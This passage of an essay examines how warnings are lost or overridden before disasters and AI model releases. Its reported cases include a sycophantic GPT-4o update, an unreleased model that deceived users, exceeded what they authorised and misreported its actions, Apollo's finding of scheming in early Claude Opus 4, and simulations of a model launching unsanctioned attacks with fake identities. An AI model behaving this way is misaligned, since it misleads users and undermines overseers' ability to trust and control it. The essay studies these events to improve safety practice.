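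A smaller loss of information may have mattered as much. The day before the first crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same plane. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and the crew regained control by using two switches that cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain's entry in the maintenance log was honest and probably seemed complete to the captain, but it reported several warning lights without mentioning the switches. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted that the next crew therefore lacked a fact that could have helped them.

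### Nokia

Information is lost in similar ways when no lives are at stake. Timo Vuori and Quy Huy (2016) interviewed 76 people, mostly Nokia managers and engineers, about how the company lost its lead in smartphones between 2005 and 2010. Top managers feared competitors and shareholders, and pressed their staff for quick results. Middle managers feared the top managers, some of whom shouted at people who brought bad news, so the middle managers kept quiet about how far behind Nokia's software was, or promised more than they could deliver.

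Most of these concerns went unspoken or got lost on the way up. Unlike Challenger's engineers, many of Nokia's middle managers never made their case. But Vuori and Huy relied on people's memories of a famous failure, and former managers have an obvious reason to say their bosses wouldn't listen. Nokia might also have lost to Apple even if its managers had been fully candid.

### What inquiries cannot show

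Investigators start from a disaster and work backwards, which makes warnings look clearer than they were. Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s that knowing how an event turned out makes people think it was more predictable. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people judged a surgeon's decision to operate more harshly if the patient died than if the patient lived, even when the surgeon had the same information in both cases.

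Hindsight also affects what witnesses say. Lucas, the director of Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch, and that he would have thought differently if he had known what he heard in testimony that week. Nobody can tell how he would have reacted at five o'clock on the morning of the launch, and few people in his position would say that they would have gone ahead anyway.

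Rockwell, which built the orbiter, gave a second, much less famous warning on the morning of Challenger's last launch. It was worried that ice from the launch tower might damage the heat tiles, and its representative said that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich consulted other engineers, who had calculated that falling ice wouldn't hit the shuttle, and went ahead with the launch. The commission criticised that decision and found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but determined that ice did not cause the accident.

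Two contractors had concerns about the cold that morning, but only one had identified what would destroy the shuttle. If the boosters had held and the ice had done the damage instead, historians would now be studying how Rockwell worded its concerns, and Boisjoly's warning might get little attention.

The Columbia board nearly drew a false conclusion from a biased sample of this kind. Five of the seven known cases of foam loss from that part of the tank had happened on Columbia, and the board considered faulting NASA for missing the pattern. Then it noticed that Columbia had been photographed more often, with usable pictures from 26 of its 28 missions but only 14 of the shuttle Discovery's 30.

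Inquiries as a whole have a similar gap, because nobody investigates the launches that went well. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 launches draw a serious objection, that managers proceed every time, and that 1 per cent of launches end in disaster whether or not anyone objected. There will be about ten disasters, about two of them after an objection. The inquiries into those two will each report an ignored warning, even though the warnings carried no information.

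Now suppose that the objections are informative, and that disaster follows 3 per cent of the launches that draw one and 0.5 per cent of the others. There would again be about ten disasters, but six would follow an objection. A report on any one disaster would look much the same as before. To tell the two situations apart, someone would also have to count the objections made before safe launches. People on the Challenger call failed to make the same kind of comparison.

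Even in the second case, 194 of the 200 objections would come before a safe flight. An engineer who warned of a 3 per cent chance of losing the crew would still be right if the shuttle landed safely, and avoiding that risk would be well worth a day's delay.

A fair comparison would therefore have to cover every launch decision over some period, including launches that managers called off. It would need records, written before anyone knew the outcome, of each concern and how far up the management chain it went. People who didn't know the outcome would have to judge how strong the evidence for each concern was. For cancelled launches, engineers would have to test the suspect part to find out whether it would have failed.

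Successful warnings would lead to cancelled launches, which are easy to overlook. On 27 January, the day before the accident, NASA called off Challenger's launch because of high winds. The same managers were evidently able to stop a launch when the danger was familiar and easy to measure. They had no written limit for the temperature of the joint, so the engineers had to argue for one overnight.

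In a 2008 study of near misses, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to assess the manager of an imaginary space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, escaped disaster by luck or failed. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one who failed. The result fits Vaughan's account of how each safe flight made O-ring damage more acceptable, and it suggests that organisations don't examine lucky escapes closely enough to learn from them.

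But neither that experiment nor the accident reports show how often a warning was right, how often one stopped a launch, or how often managers rejected one and no accident followed. No study seems to have counted these outcomes for a complete set of launches. An AI developer could start such a record with fairly little effort by logging every concern testers raise before each release, including releases that go well.

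## Documented release decisions at AI developers

No inquiry like the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger disaster, has examined an AI developer's release decisions. Outsiders learn about these decisions from the companies' accounts, from journalists who interview staff and, occasionally, from court documents. The best-documented case is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025, and even in that case, accounts disagree about how clearly anyone had warned of the problem.

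### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year. OpenAI explained in a post-mortem a week later that the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. People often like agreement, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

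The update had done well in the usual review. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the *New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some of its users, who preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day.

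None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not part of the release process. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The only warning in OpenAI's review came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

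OpenAI acknowledges that it then had to choose whether to withhold an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had liked the model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours.

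The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because people enjoy flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and that a sycophantic update wins its user trial 80 per cent of the time and a sound one 50 per cent. A win then raises the probability that the update is sycophantic from 10 to 15 per cent. If expert testers are three times as likely to feel that something is off when a model is sycophantic, their remark raises it further, to 35 per cent. OpenAI weighed the trial result against the testers' remark, but on these assumptions both were evidence of sycophancy.

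OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call". It promised that staff would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception or unreliability could block a launch even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even minor updates.

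### How clearly the testers warned

According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, partly because some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. The reporters write that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

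The Decoder's widely read summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, makes the still stronger claim that the team "warned against the release" and management approved it anyway to favour engagement.

| Account | What the testers conveyed | Why the launch went ahead | What happened to the concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A feeling that something was off, and worries about tone | Users in the trial liked the model | Partly unspoken, partly discounted |
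| Hill and Valentino-DeVries | HH felt off and was too validating | Metrics "won out over vibes" | Discounted or overridden |
| The Decoder | A warning against release | Management put engagement first | Overridden |

If the decision makers heard only that the model felt slightly off, they didn't hear the real concern, and they gave too little weight to what they did hear. Some testers may not have recognised the flattery and so withheld nothing, in which case "unnoticed" may describe their concern better than "unspoken". If the decision makers understood that HH's flattery kept people talking, and released the model for that reason, the release was an override.

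The accounts may conflict less than they seem. The team could have discussed sycophancy in the Slack channel, which was not part of formal hands-on testing, and mentioned only tone in its test reports. The messages aren't public, and it isn't clear when the channel opened or whether anyone with the power to stop the launch read it. Both sides also have motives that could affect their accounts. Misjudging a vague worry is less embarrassing for OpenAI than knowingly choosing growth over users' welfare, and a team member looking back after the public outcry might remember a clearer warning than the team gave.

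OpenAI's decision three days later to replace HH with GG, the version from late March, is easier to classify. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described GG as having "more balanced behavior". But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of those. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company knew about the fault and accepted it to keep those gains, so this was an override whichever account of HH is right.

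OpenAI also had other relevant information that nobody seems to have put together. In March 2025 Altman received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he asked a few lieutenants to look into it. In late 2024 some of OpenAI's safety researchers had worked with MIT on a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This correlation doesn't show that heavy use caused the outcomes, since lonely people may use chatbots more. But the product team was counting daily return visits as a sign of success, and someone who knew both that and the study's finding might have been warier of HH's winning result.

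In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how an earlier model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let the companion app Replika use OpenAI's technology. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told reporters that harm to some users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Yet four years after that debate, OpenAI's release process did not test whether a chatbot told vulnerable people what they wanted to hear.

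### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to handle complex tasks with less human supervision. It "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers raised concerns about it during internal testing (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

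*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It was worse at staying within what users had authorised and at telling them accurately what it had done. These are much the same faults as in the invented contractor's transcripts.

OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of Astra 6.1 at an awkward time, one day before its annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, according to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026). Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company made it.

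In this case a concern reached the decision-makers, and the company acted on it against its commercial interest. There is no public information about how it reached them. An automated test may have detected the problem, or a junior tester may have noticed something and persuaded others to measure it. It is also not known whether anyone argued for releasing the model. If most of the safety staff agreed that the model had failed, the case is weak evidence about whether a lone objector would be heeded.

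Test results had also delayed an earlier model in the same family. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyberattack abilities. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards before release. It launched the model later that month.

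### Whether a concern needs a number

The April 2025 launch went ahead when testers had only a feeling that something was wrong, but OpenAI cancelled the launch in September 2026, when researchers had two test results. The measurements may explain the different decisions.

Developers might have good reasons to give measured results more weight than testers' impressions. A finding like "worse than its predecessor in two evaluations" can pass through several summaries with its meaning intact, whereas "felt off" can easily turn into "minor feedback on tone". Colleagues who doubt a number can rerun the test. A company can also decide in advance what score will stop a launch, so that testers don't have to quantify a danger overnight, as Boisjoly was asked to do before the Challenger launch and couldn't.

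But the two cases differ in too many other ways. OpenAI's rules had changed, since it promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch only after the GPT-4o rollback. Public pressure had also grown. Kanchwala points to the Hugging Face breach that summer and a separate incident in which an OpenAI model accessed Australia's health system database. Anthropic's leadership had called for the industry to slow down, and Altman had agreed. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

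The danger was different too, since a deceptive model that can operate other software could do damage that a rollback wouldn't undo. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it still had a new model to sell. Any of these differences could explain the outcome without the measurements, and two cases are too few to distinguish between the five explanations.

In July 2025 OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone would be able to download. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records that the company wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and mentions no test that the model had failed. Altman stressed that nobody can take weights back once they are out. The company released the model a few weeks later. A general worry was apparently enough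 to delay this release, perhaps because a mistake would have been permanent.

A case at Anthropic better fits the suspicion that concerns get answered when test results support them. In its May 2025 safety report for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early version and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that version, even to staff. Anthropic evidently responded to the concern. It attributed much of the problem to a training flaw it had since fixed, and judged from its own tests that the final model was much better. But Apollo was an invited expert under contract to look for exactly this, so its opinion would have been hard to overlook even without numbers.

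OpenAI's plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT drew objections from outside advisers and from within the company. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would consult a new council of outside experts about users' wellbeing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the council had objected to the plan, and that the company's system for estimating age had at one point mistaken about 12 per cent of minors for adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be foolproof. An executive had also opposed the plan before OpenAI dismissed her, for reasons it said were unrelated. OpenAI delayed the feature more than once, and later in March the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The 12 per cent figure may have weighed heavily in that decision, or the advisers' opinion may have been enough.

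Numbers can also give people false reassurance. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Yet on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. Jackson quotes examples, including fake identities that the model used to deceive software developers. The tests were different, so both results may be correct. But an executive who had seen only OpenAI's result would have had a measurement suggesting that the risk of unauthorised behaviour had fallen.

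It may therefore be more useful to ask how quickly a tester's feeling can be turned into a measurement. In the GPT-4o case, someone could have written 200 prompts containing bad ideas and given them to both versions of the model. If the old version had praised 30 of the ideas and the new one 80 (invented figures), the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. This might take a day or two, but the testers would first have had to work out that what felt "off" was flattery, and someone would have had to give them the time.

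No public case since then shows OpenAI keeping the hardest part of its promise, which was to block a launch over a qualitative concern even when every test looked good. The July 2025 postponement comes closest.

### Bard and the first GPT-4o

Disputes over hurried launches go back to at least 2023. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public that March, four months after ChatGPT appeared. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tried Bard before the launch had called it "a pathological liar" and said its scuba diving advice could lead to serious injury or death. One of them wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch," in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. Google launched Bard even though more than one employee had voiced concerns.

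Accounts of Google's formal review of Bard differ. Jen Gennai led the group that checked products against Google's AI principles. Members of the group judged that Bard wasn't ready, and Bloomberg reported that Gennai overruled them. The *New York Times* reported that she had removed their recommendation to block the launch from the document and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to rule on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions, added further risks, and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with safeguards and disclaimers.

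If Gennai is right, the leaders heard the evidence and decided to proceed despite it, though perhaps without knowing that their own reviewers wanted to stop. If the newspaper's sources are right, part of the concern never reached the leaders. Comparing the drafts would probably show which account is correct, but they are not public.

When OpenAI launched the original GPT-4o in May 2024, staff instead complained about the testing itself. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance, that employees were invited to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe, and that the tests for catastrophic risks took a single week. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. OpenAI replied that it had compressed the testing but had not cut corners. These statements can both be true, since a team can finish every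 test on its list and still have no time to look into a strange result.

The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that a fuller analysis after the launch had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards permitted. OpenAI's published safety report rated the model's persuasiveness "medium", which its rules allowed for release. Whichever account is correct, the episode shows how a short schedule can leave testers without enough time to find problems, so that concerns are never raised even if nobody suppresses them.

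### What companies choose to disclose

OpenAI takes up most of this history partly because journalists follow it closely and partly because it has published so much. The programmer Simon Willison criticised its short first statement about the April 2025 rollback as "relatively thin", but he was delighted with the longer post-mortem, which explained how OpenAI tests and approves updates. In that post-mortem, OpenAI also admitted that it had launched the update despite its own testers' doubts, which gave critics material they would have struggled to find at a company that published nothing.

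Firms that publish post-mortems look worse than firms that publish none, much as the more candid nursing units in Edmondson's study appeared to make more errors. Suppose journalists uncover one in four cases at a company that publishes nothing. If that company mishandles twelve serious concerns, the public learns of three, so it looks better than a company that mishandles four and publishes them all.

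Candour also varies within a company. Jackson criticises OpenAI for apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

The records of other developers are patchier, and some reveal almost nothing about internal disagreement:

- **Google DeepMind** made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a safety report only weeks later. Google's explanation was that the first release had been experimental. Critics complained about the missing report, but no detailed account of an internal objection has come out.
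- **xAI** apologised in July 2025 after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. The company blamed a code change that had been active for 16 hours. It described the faulty instructions in some detail but did not say who had reviewed the change or whether anyone had doubts about it.
- **Anthropic** maintained in August 2026 that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down as OpenAI had, according to Axios. That is the company's position, and it gives no indication of how many of its staff agreed.

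Companies' replies to reporters are not always reliable. In 2024 a former OpenAI employee told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used the model. After the story appeared, he confirmed that some of them had used it and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

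In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal Meta messages filed in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. Senior child-safety staff had objected in early 2024 to chatbots that could engage in romantic role-play involving minors, and employees wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had rejected parental controls. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking documents to mislead, which is possible because lawyers choose messages that help their case. But if the messages mean what they appear to mean, experienced staff objected clearly and the company overrode them, so measures to keep concerns from getting lost would have done little to help.

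Cases where information pooling worked are probably the hardest to find. OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Developers may have dropped other models because one tester noticed a problem and the people deciding on the release listened, and outsiders would have no reason to know those models existed.

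## What AI staff say about raising concerns

People who work on AI can describe what happens to concerns that outsiders never hear about. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed them since about 2020. More recent testimony comes mostly from anonymous sources and people who have just left their jobs. Those who left probably have more to complain about than the colleagues who stayed.

### Studies of practitioners

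For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on making AI fair and accountable. The interviewees' companies mostly acted after outside pressure, such as bad press. The work rarely counted in performance reviews, so volunteers did much of it. The interviewees wanted someone to have the power to veto an AI system, but had not settled on who.

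For *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and three colleagues surveyed 115 people who build software and interviewed 21, across five continents, about ethical concerns they had had at work. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether a whole industry should exist. Even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve them. Company incentives or insecure personal circumstances held some people back. For example, an engineer whose visa depends on the job risks losing the right to stay in the country, as well as a salary, by arguing with a manager.

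Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need power, preferably collective power, as well as help spotting ethical problems. Google's staff had collective power in 2018, when about 4,000 of them signed a letter against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage and the company decided not to renew it. A contractor who has read two strange transcripts can't easily gather that much support within a few days.

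*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) draws on about 25 interviews with people whose job was to bring ethics into AI products. Their companies prioritised launches. Managers ran teams by metrics, and ethical problems are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also cut ethics staff off from the colleagues they relied on. These staff had little formal authority, so they had to depend on personal influence, and they often took a high personal risk when they raised an issue. The risk seemed worst for people from marginalised backgrounds.

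*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a later survey of 217 software practitioners, complicates that last finding. Women, people of colour and disabled people reported ethical concerns more often than others did and felt more able to act on them. Both results could be true, since people may feel able to speak and still face worse consequences than others for doing so.

For *Power and Play* (2024), Widder and colleagues had three company teams and one team of activists play a game designed to start discussions about AI ethics. They then asked the players how the game compared with their usual conversations. Willingness to criticise depended on who had power in the group and on what people considered within the team's "scope". The researchers doubted that the game would change any real product, but thought it might help people find allies, which could matter to someone who believes they are alone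 in their doubts.

People volunteered for all of these studies, so the results, like those of the 2003 interviews on silence, don't show how often concerns fail. Most participants were also thinking about privacy, bias or similar issues, which are quite different from a model breaking out of its test environment. Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of staff at the leading AI developers. Groups that support whistleblowers hear from some of these staff, but mainly from those already thinking of going outside the company.

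*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covers an earlier report that the US government commissioned from a firm called Gladstone AI. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people, including staff of the leading developers, and one author told Perrigo that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". But Gladstone spoke to selected people and did not calculate a failure rate.

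A more useful survey would ask everyone who tested a particular model whether they saw anything that should have delayed its release, whether they told anyone who could act, and what happened next. Even 200 anonymous answers would give a rough first estimate of *s*, the chance that a person who notices a danger speaks up.

### What serving staff tell reporters

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside and around the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Staff feared executives would choose profits over safety.

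The complaint that executives are out of touch describes a pooling failure, whereas executives who knowingly put profits first would be overriding their staff. The complaint about profits was also a prediction, because the companies had not released the models in question.

The two dozen sources are a small share of the thousands of people the two companies employ, and some worked at neither, though two dozen is a lot for a news story. It is also unclear how many had told their executives what they told Mills. A researcher who complains to a reporter that the chief executive is out of touch, but has never said so to anyone senior, has kept the same silence they are criticizing.

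OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed some training for security reasons. Both replies concern what the companies do about risk, not whether executives know what worries their staff.

### Two resignations

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major launches. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years and 12 launch reports, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*.

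Robinson's main complaint was haste. He wrote that OpenAI finds problems and then improves its safeguards, and that this trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. He had also never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

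*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a kinder passage, in which Robinson calls his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He does not allege in any passage quoted in the press that anyone suppressed a finding or punished a tester for reporting one.

His account is therefore mainly evidence about concerns that go unnoticed. A hurried team with no one from aviation may miss a pattern that an accident investigator would recognise. He does not allege that anyone suppressed findings, which is some evidence that no one did, because he wrote the launch reports and was fairly well placed to see findings disappear. But he could not have seen a finding that someone dropped before it reached him.

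OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening security and working more with outside evaluators. This doesn't really contradict Robinson, who had said that OpenAI fixes problems after finding them.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the same danger when he promised a bill to ban superintelligence. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Coxon also asked other staff to rethink their work.

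Yet Coxon did not believe Anthropic was cutting corners on safety at the time, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company into taking greater risks. If he is right, better information pooling would do little to address the problem that made him leave.

### Fears that executives share

Two of Coxon's senior colleagues publicly agreed with him but did not resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team lead, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Marks said that companies carry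 on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Fortune, 2026).

Staff had been candid before then. An Anthropic researcher told *The New Yorker* that he often wondered if "maybe we should just stop" (cited in Tech Brew, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that the idea of racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" (excerpted in Willison, 2026).

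These people are not too frightened to speak, and they have unusually good job prospects elsewhere. Coxon had worked at both companies, and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI. Fear of unemployment should silence fewer such people than it did at Nokia, though it may still silence contractors.

Marks's remark is harder to reconcile with the employees who told Mills that executives were out of touch. Marks and the employees may have been talking about different things. An executive can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and still not know that last week's model stole a password in two of 400 test runs. Such a test result may be unique information, even though the general fear is common information at these companies.

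General fears about AI are also relatively safe to voice. Critics even suspect the companies of encouraging them because they make the products sound powerful. A tester who says that AI could end the world within ten years is repeating what senior people say, but would be contradicting them by saying that Thursday's launch should wait a week. A company could discuss extinction very openly and still make it difficult for staff to ask for that delay.

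### The October dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information but did not say what the information was. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

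The researchers disputed this explanation and said OpenAI had penalised them for putting safety first (Pandey, 2026, *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers Over 'Breach Of Trust'*). OpenAI stood by its decision (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

OpenAI may well be right, since it has good reason to keep information about unreleased models from leaking. But a justified dismissal can still deter other people from raising concerns. Colleagues know that three researchers who talked about safety have lost their jobs, but they can't see the evidence. OpenAI can't easily publish it without revealing some of the information it wants to protect.

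Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester would forfeit $1 million in shares by losing their job, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of losing it for raising an awkward concern. The expected loss is $10,000. If the dismissals lead the tester to put the chance at 5 per cent, the expected loss becomes $50,000, even if OpenAI has never punished anyone for an internal report.

The harm this does probably depends on whether staff know what they are allowed to share. OpenAI brought four outside assessors into the company the following month, so its employees will often have to judge what they may tell an outsider. Someone who is unsure may tell the assessor nothing and also write less to colleagues. OpenAI could reduce the problem by giving staff concrete examples of what they may share and with whom.

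A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that the company had earlier warned him for sending board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. In both cases, other employees had to decide whom to believe without seeing the full record.

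### Shares and exit agreements

Departing OpenAI staff once risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to disparage the company or mention the promise itself. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this in *Vox* in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused. He estimated that the shares at stake made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

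Altman apologised. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that had Altman's signature and gave OpenAI powers of this kind. The company told former staff it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise.

The agreements bound people who were leaving, so they could not directly silence anyone in a safety review, but they could keep current staff from learning what had happened to earlier concerns. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, signed an open letter opposing such agreements. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, partly because whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct and many AI risks come from legal conduct.

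Owning ordinary shares puts a milder pressure on staff, and a company can't remove it by deleting a clause. A tester with most of their savings in the company has a reason to hope a strange transcript is a fluke. Anthropic has since gone public, so its staff can see how the share price responds to a delayed launch.

### Whether to leave or stay

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, apparently because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries.

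Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had left. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI.

When staff with doubts leave faster than their colleagues, a review is less likely to include any of them. As a rough illustration, suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 staff have serious doubts about its releases, that 30 per cent of the doubters and 10 per cent of everyone else leave each year, and that the company hires nobody. After three years, the doubters' share would fall from 10 to 5 per cent, and the chance that a panel of five randomly chosen reviewers includes at least one of them would fall from 41 to about 22 per cent. In the hidden-profile experiments, groups did far better when someone already supported the right answer, which suggests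 that this drop matters.

When AI staff resign publicly, the public learns something, but usually not much detail, because confidentiality agreements still apply after they leave. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" but did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Zoë Hitzig was more specific when she left OpenAI that week, but she was objecting to an advertising strategy the company had already announced.

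A resignation is often more informative to people who know the person. Matias (2026), an acquaintance of Robinson's, wrote that everyone should take notice when someone so pragmatic decides a problem is "too endemic to solve from the inside". Strangers can't judge a resignation this way because they know only that another safety researcher has quit.

Leike's departure in 2024 shows that senior staff face the dilemma too. By his own account, he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time before reaching a breaking point. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his statement that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He had made his case and lost, which sounds like an override. By leaving, he warned the public, but he could no longer dissent from within when OpenAI made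 later decisions.

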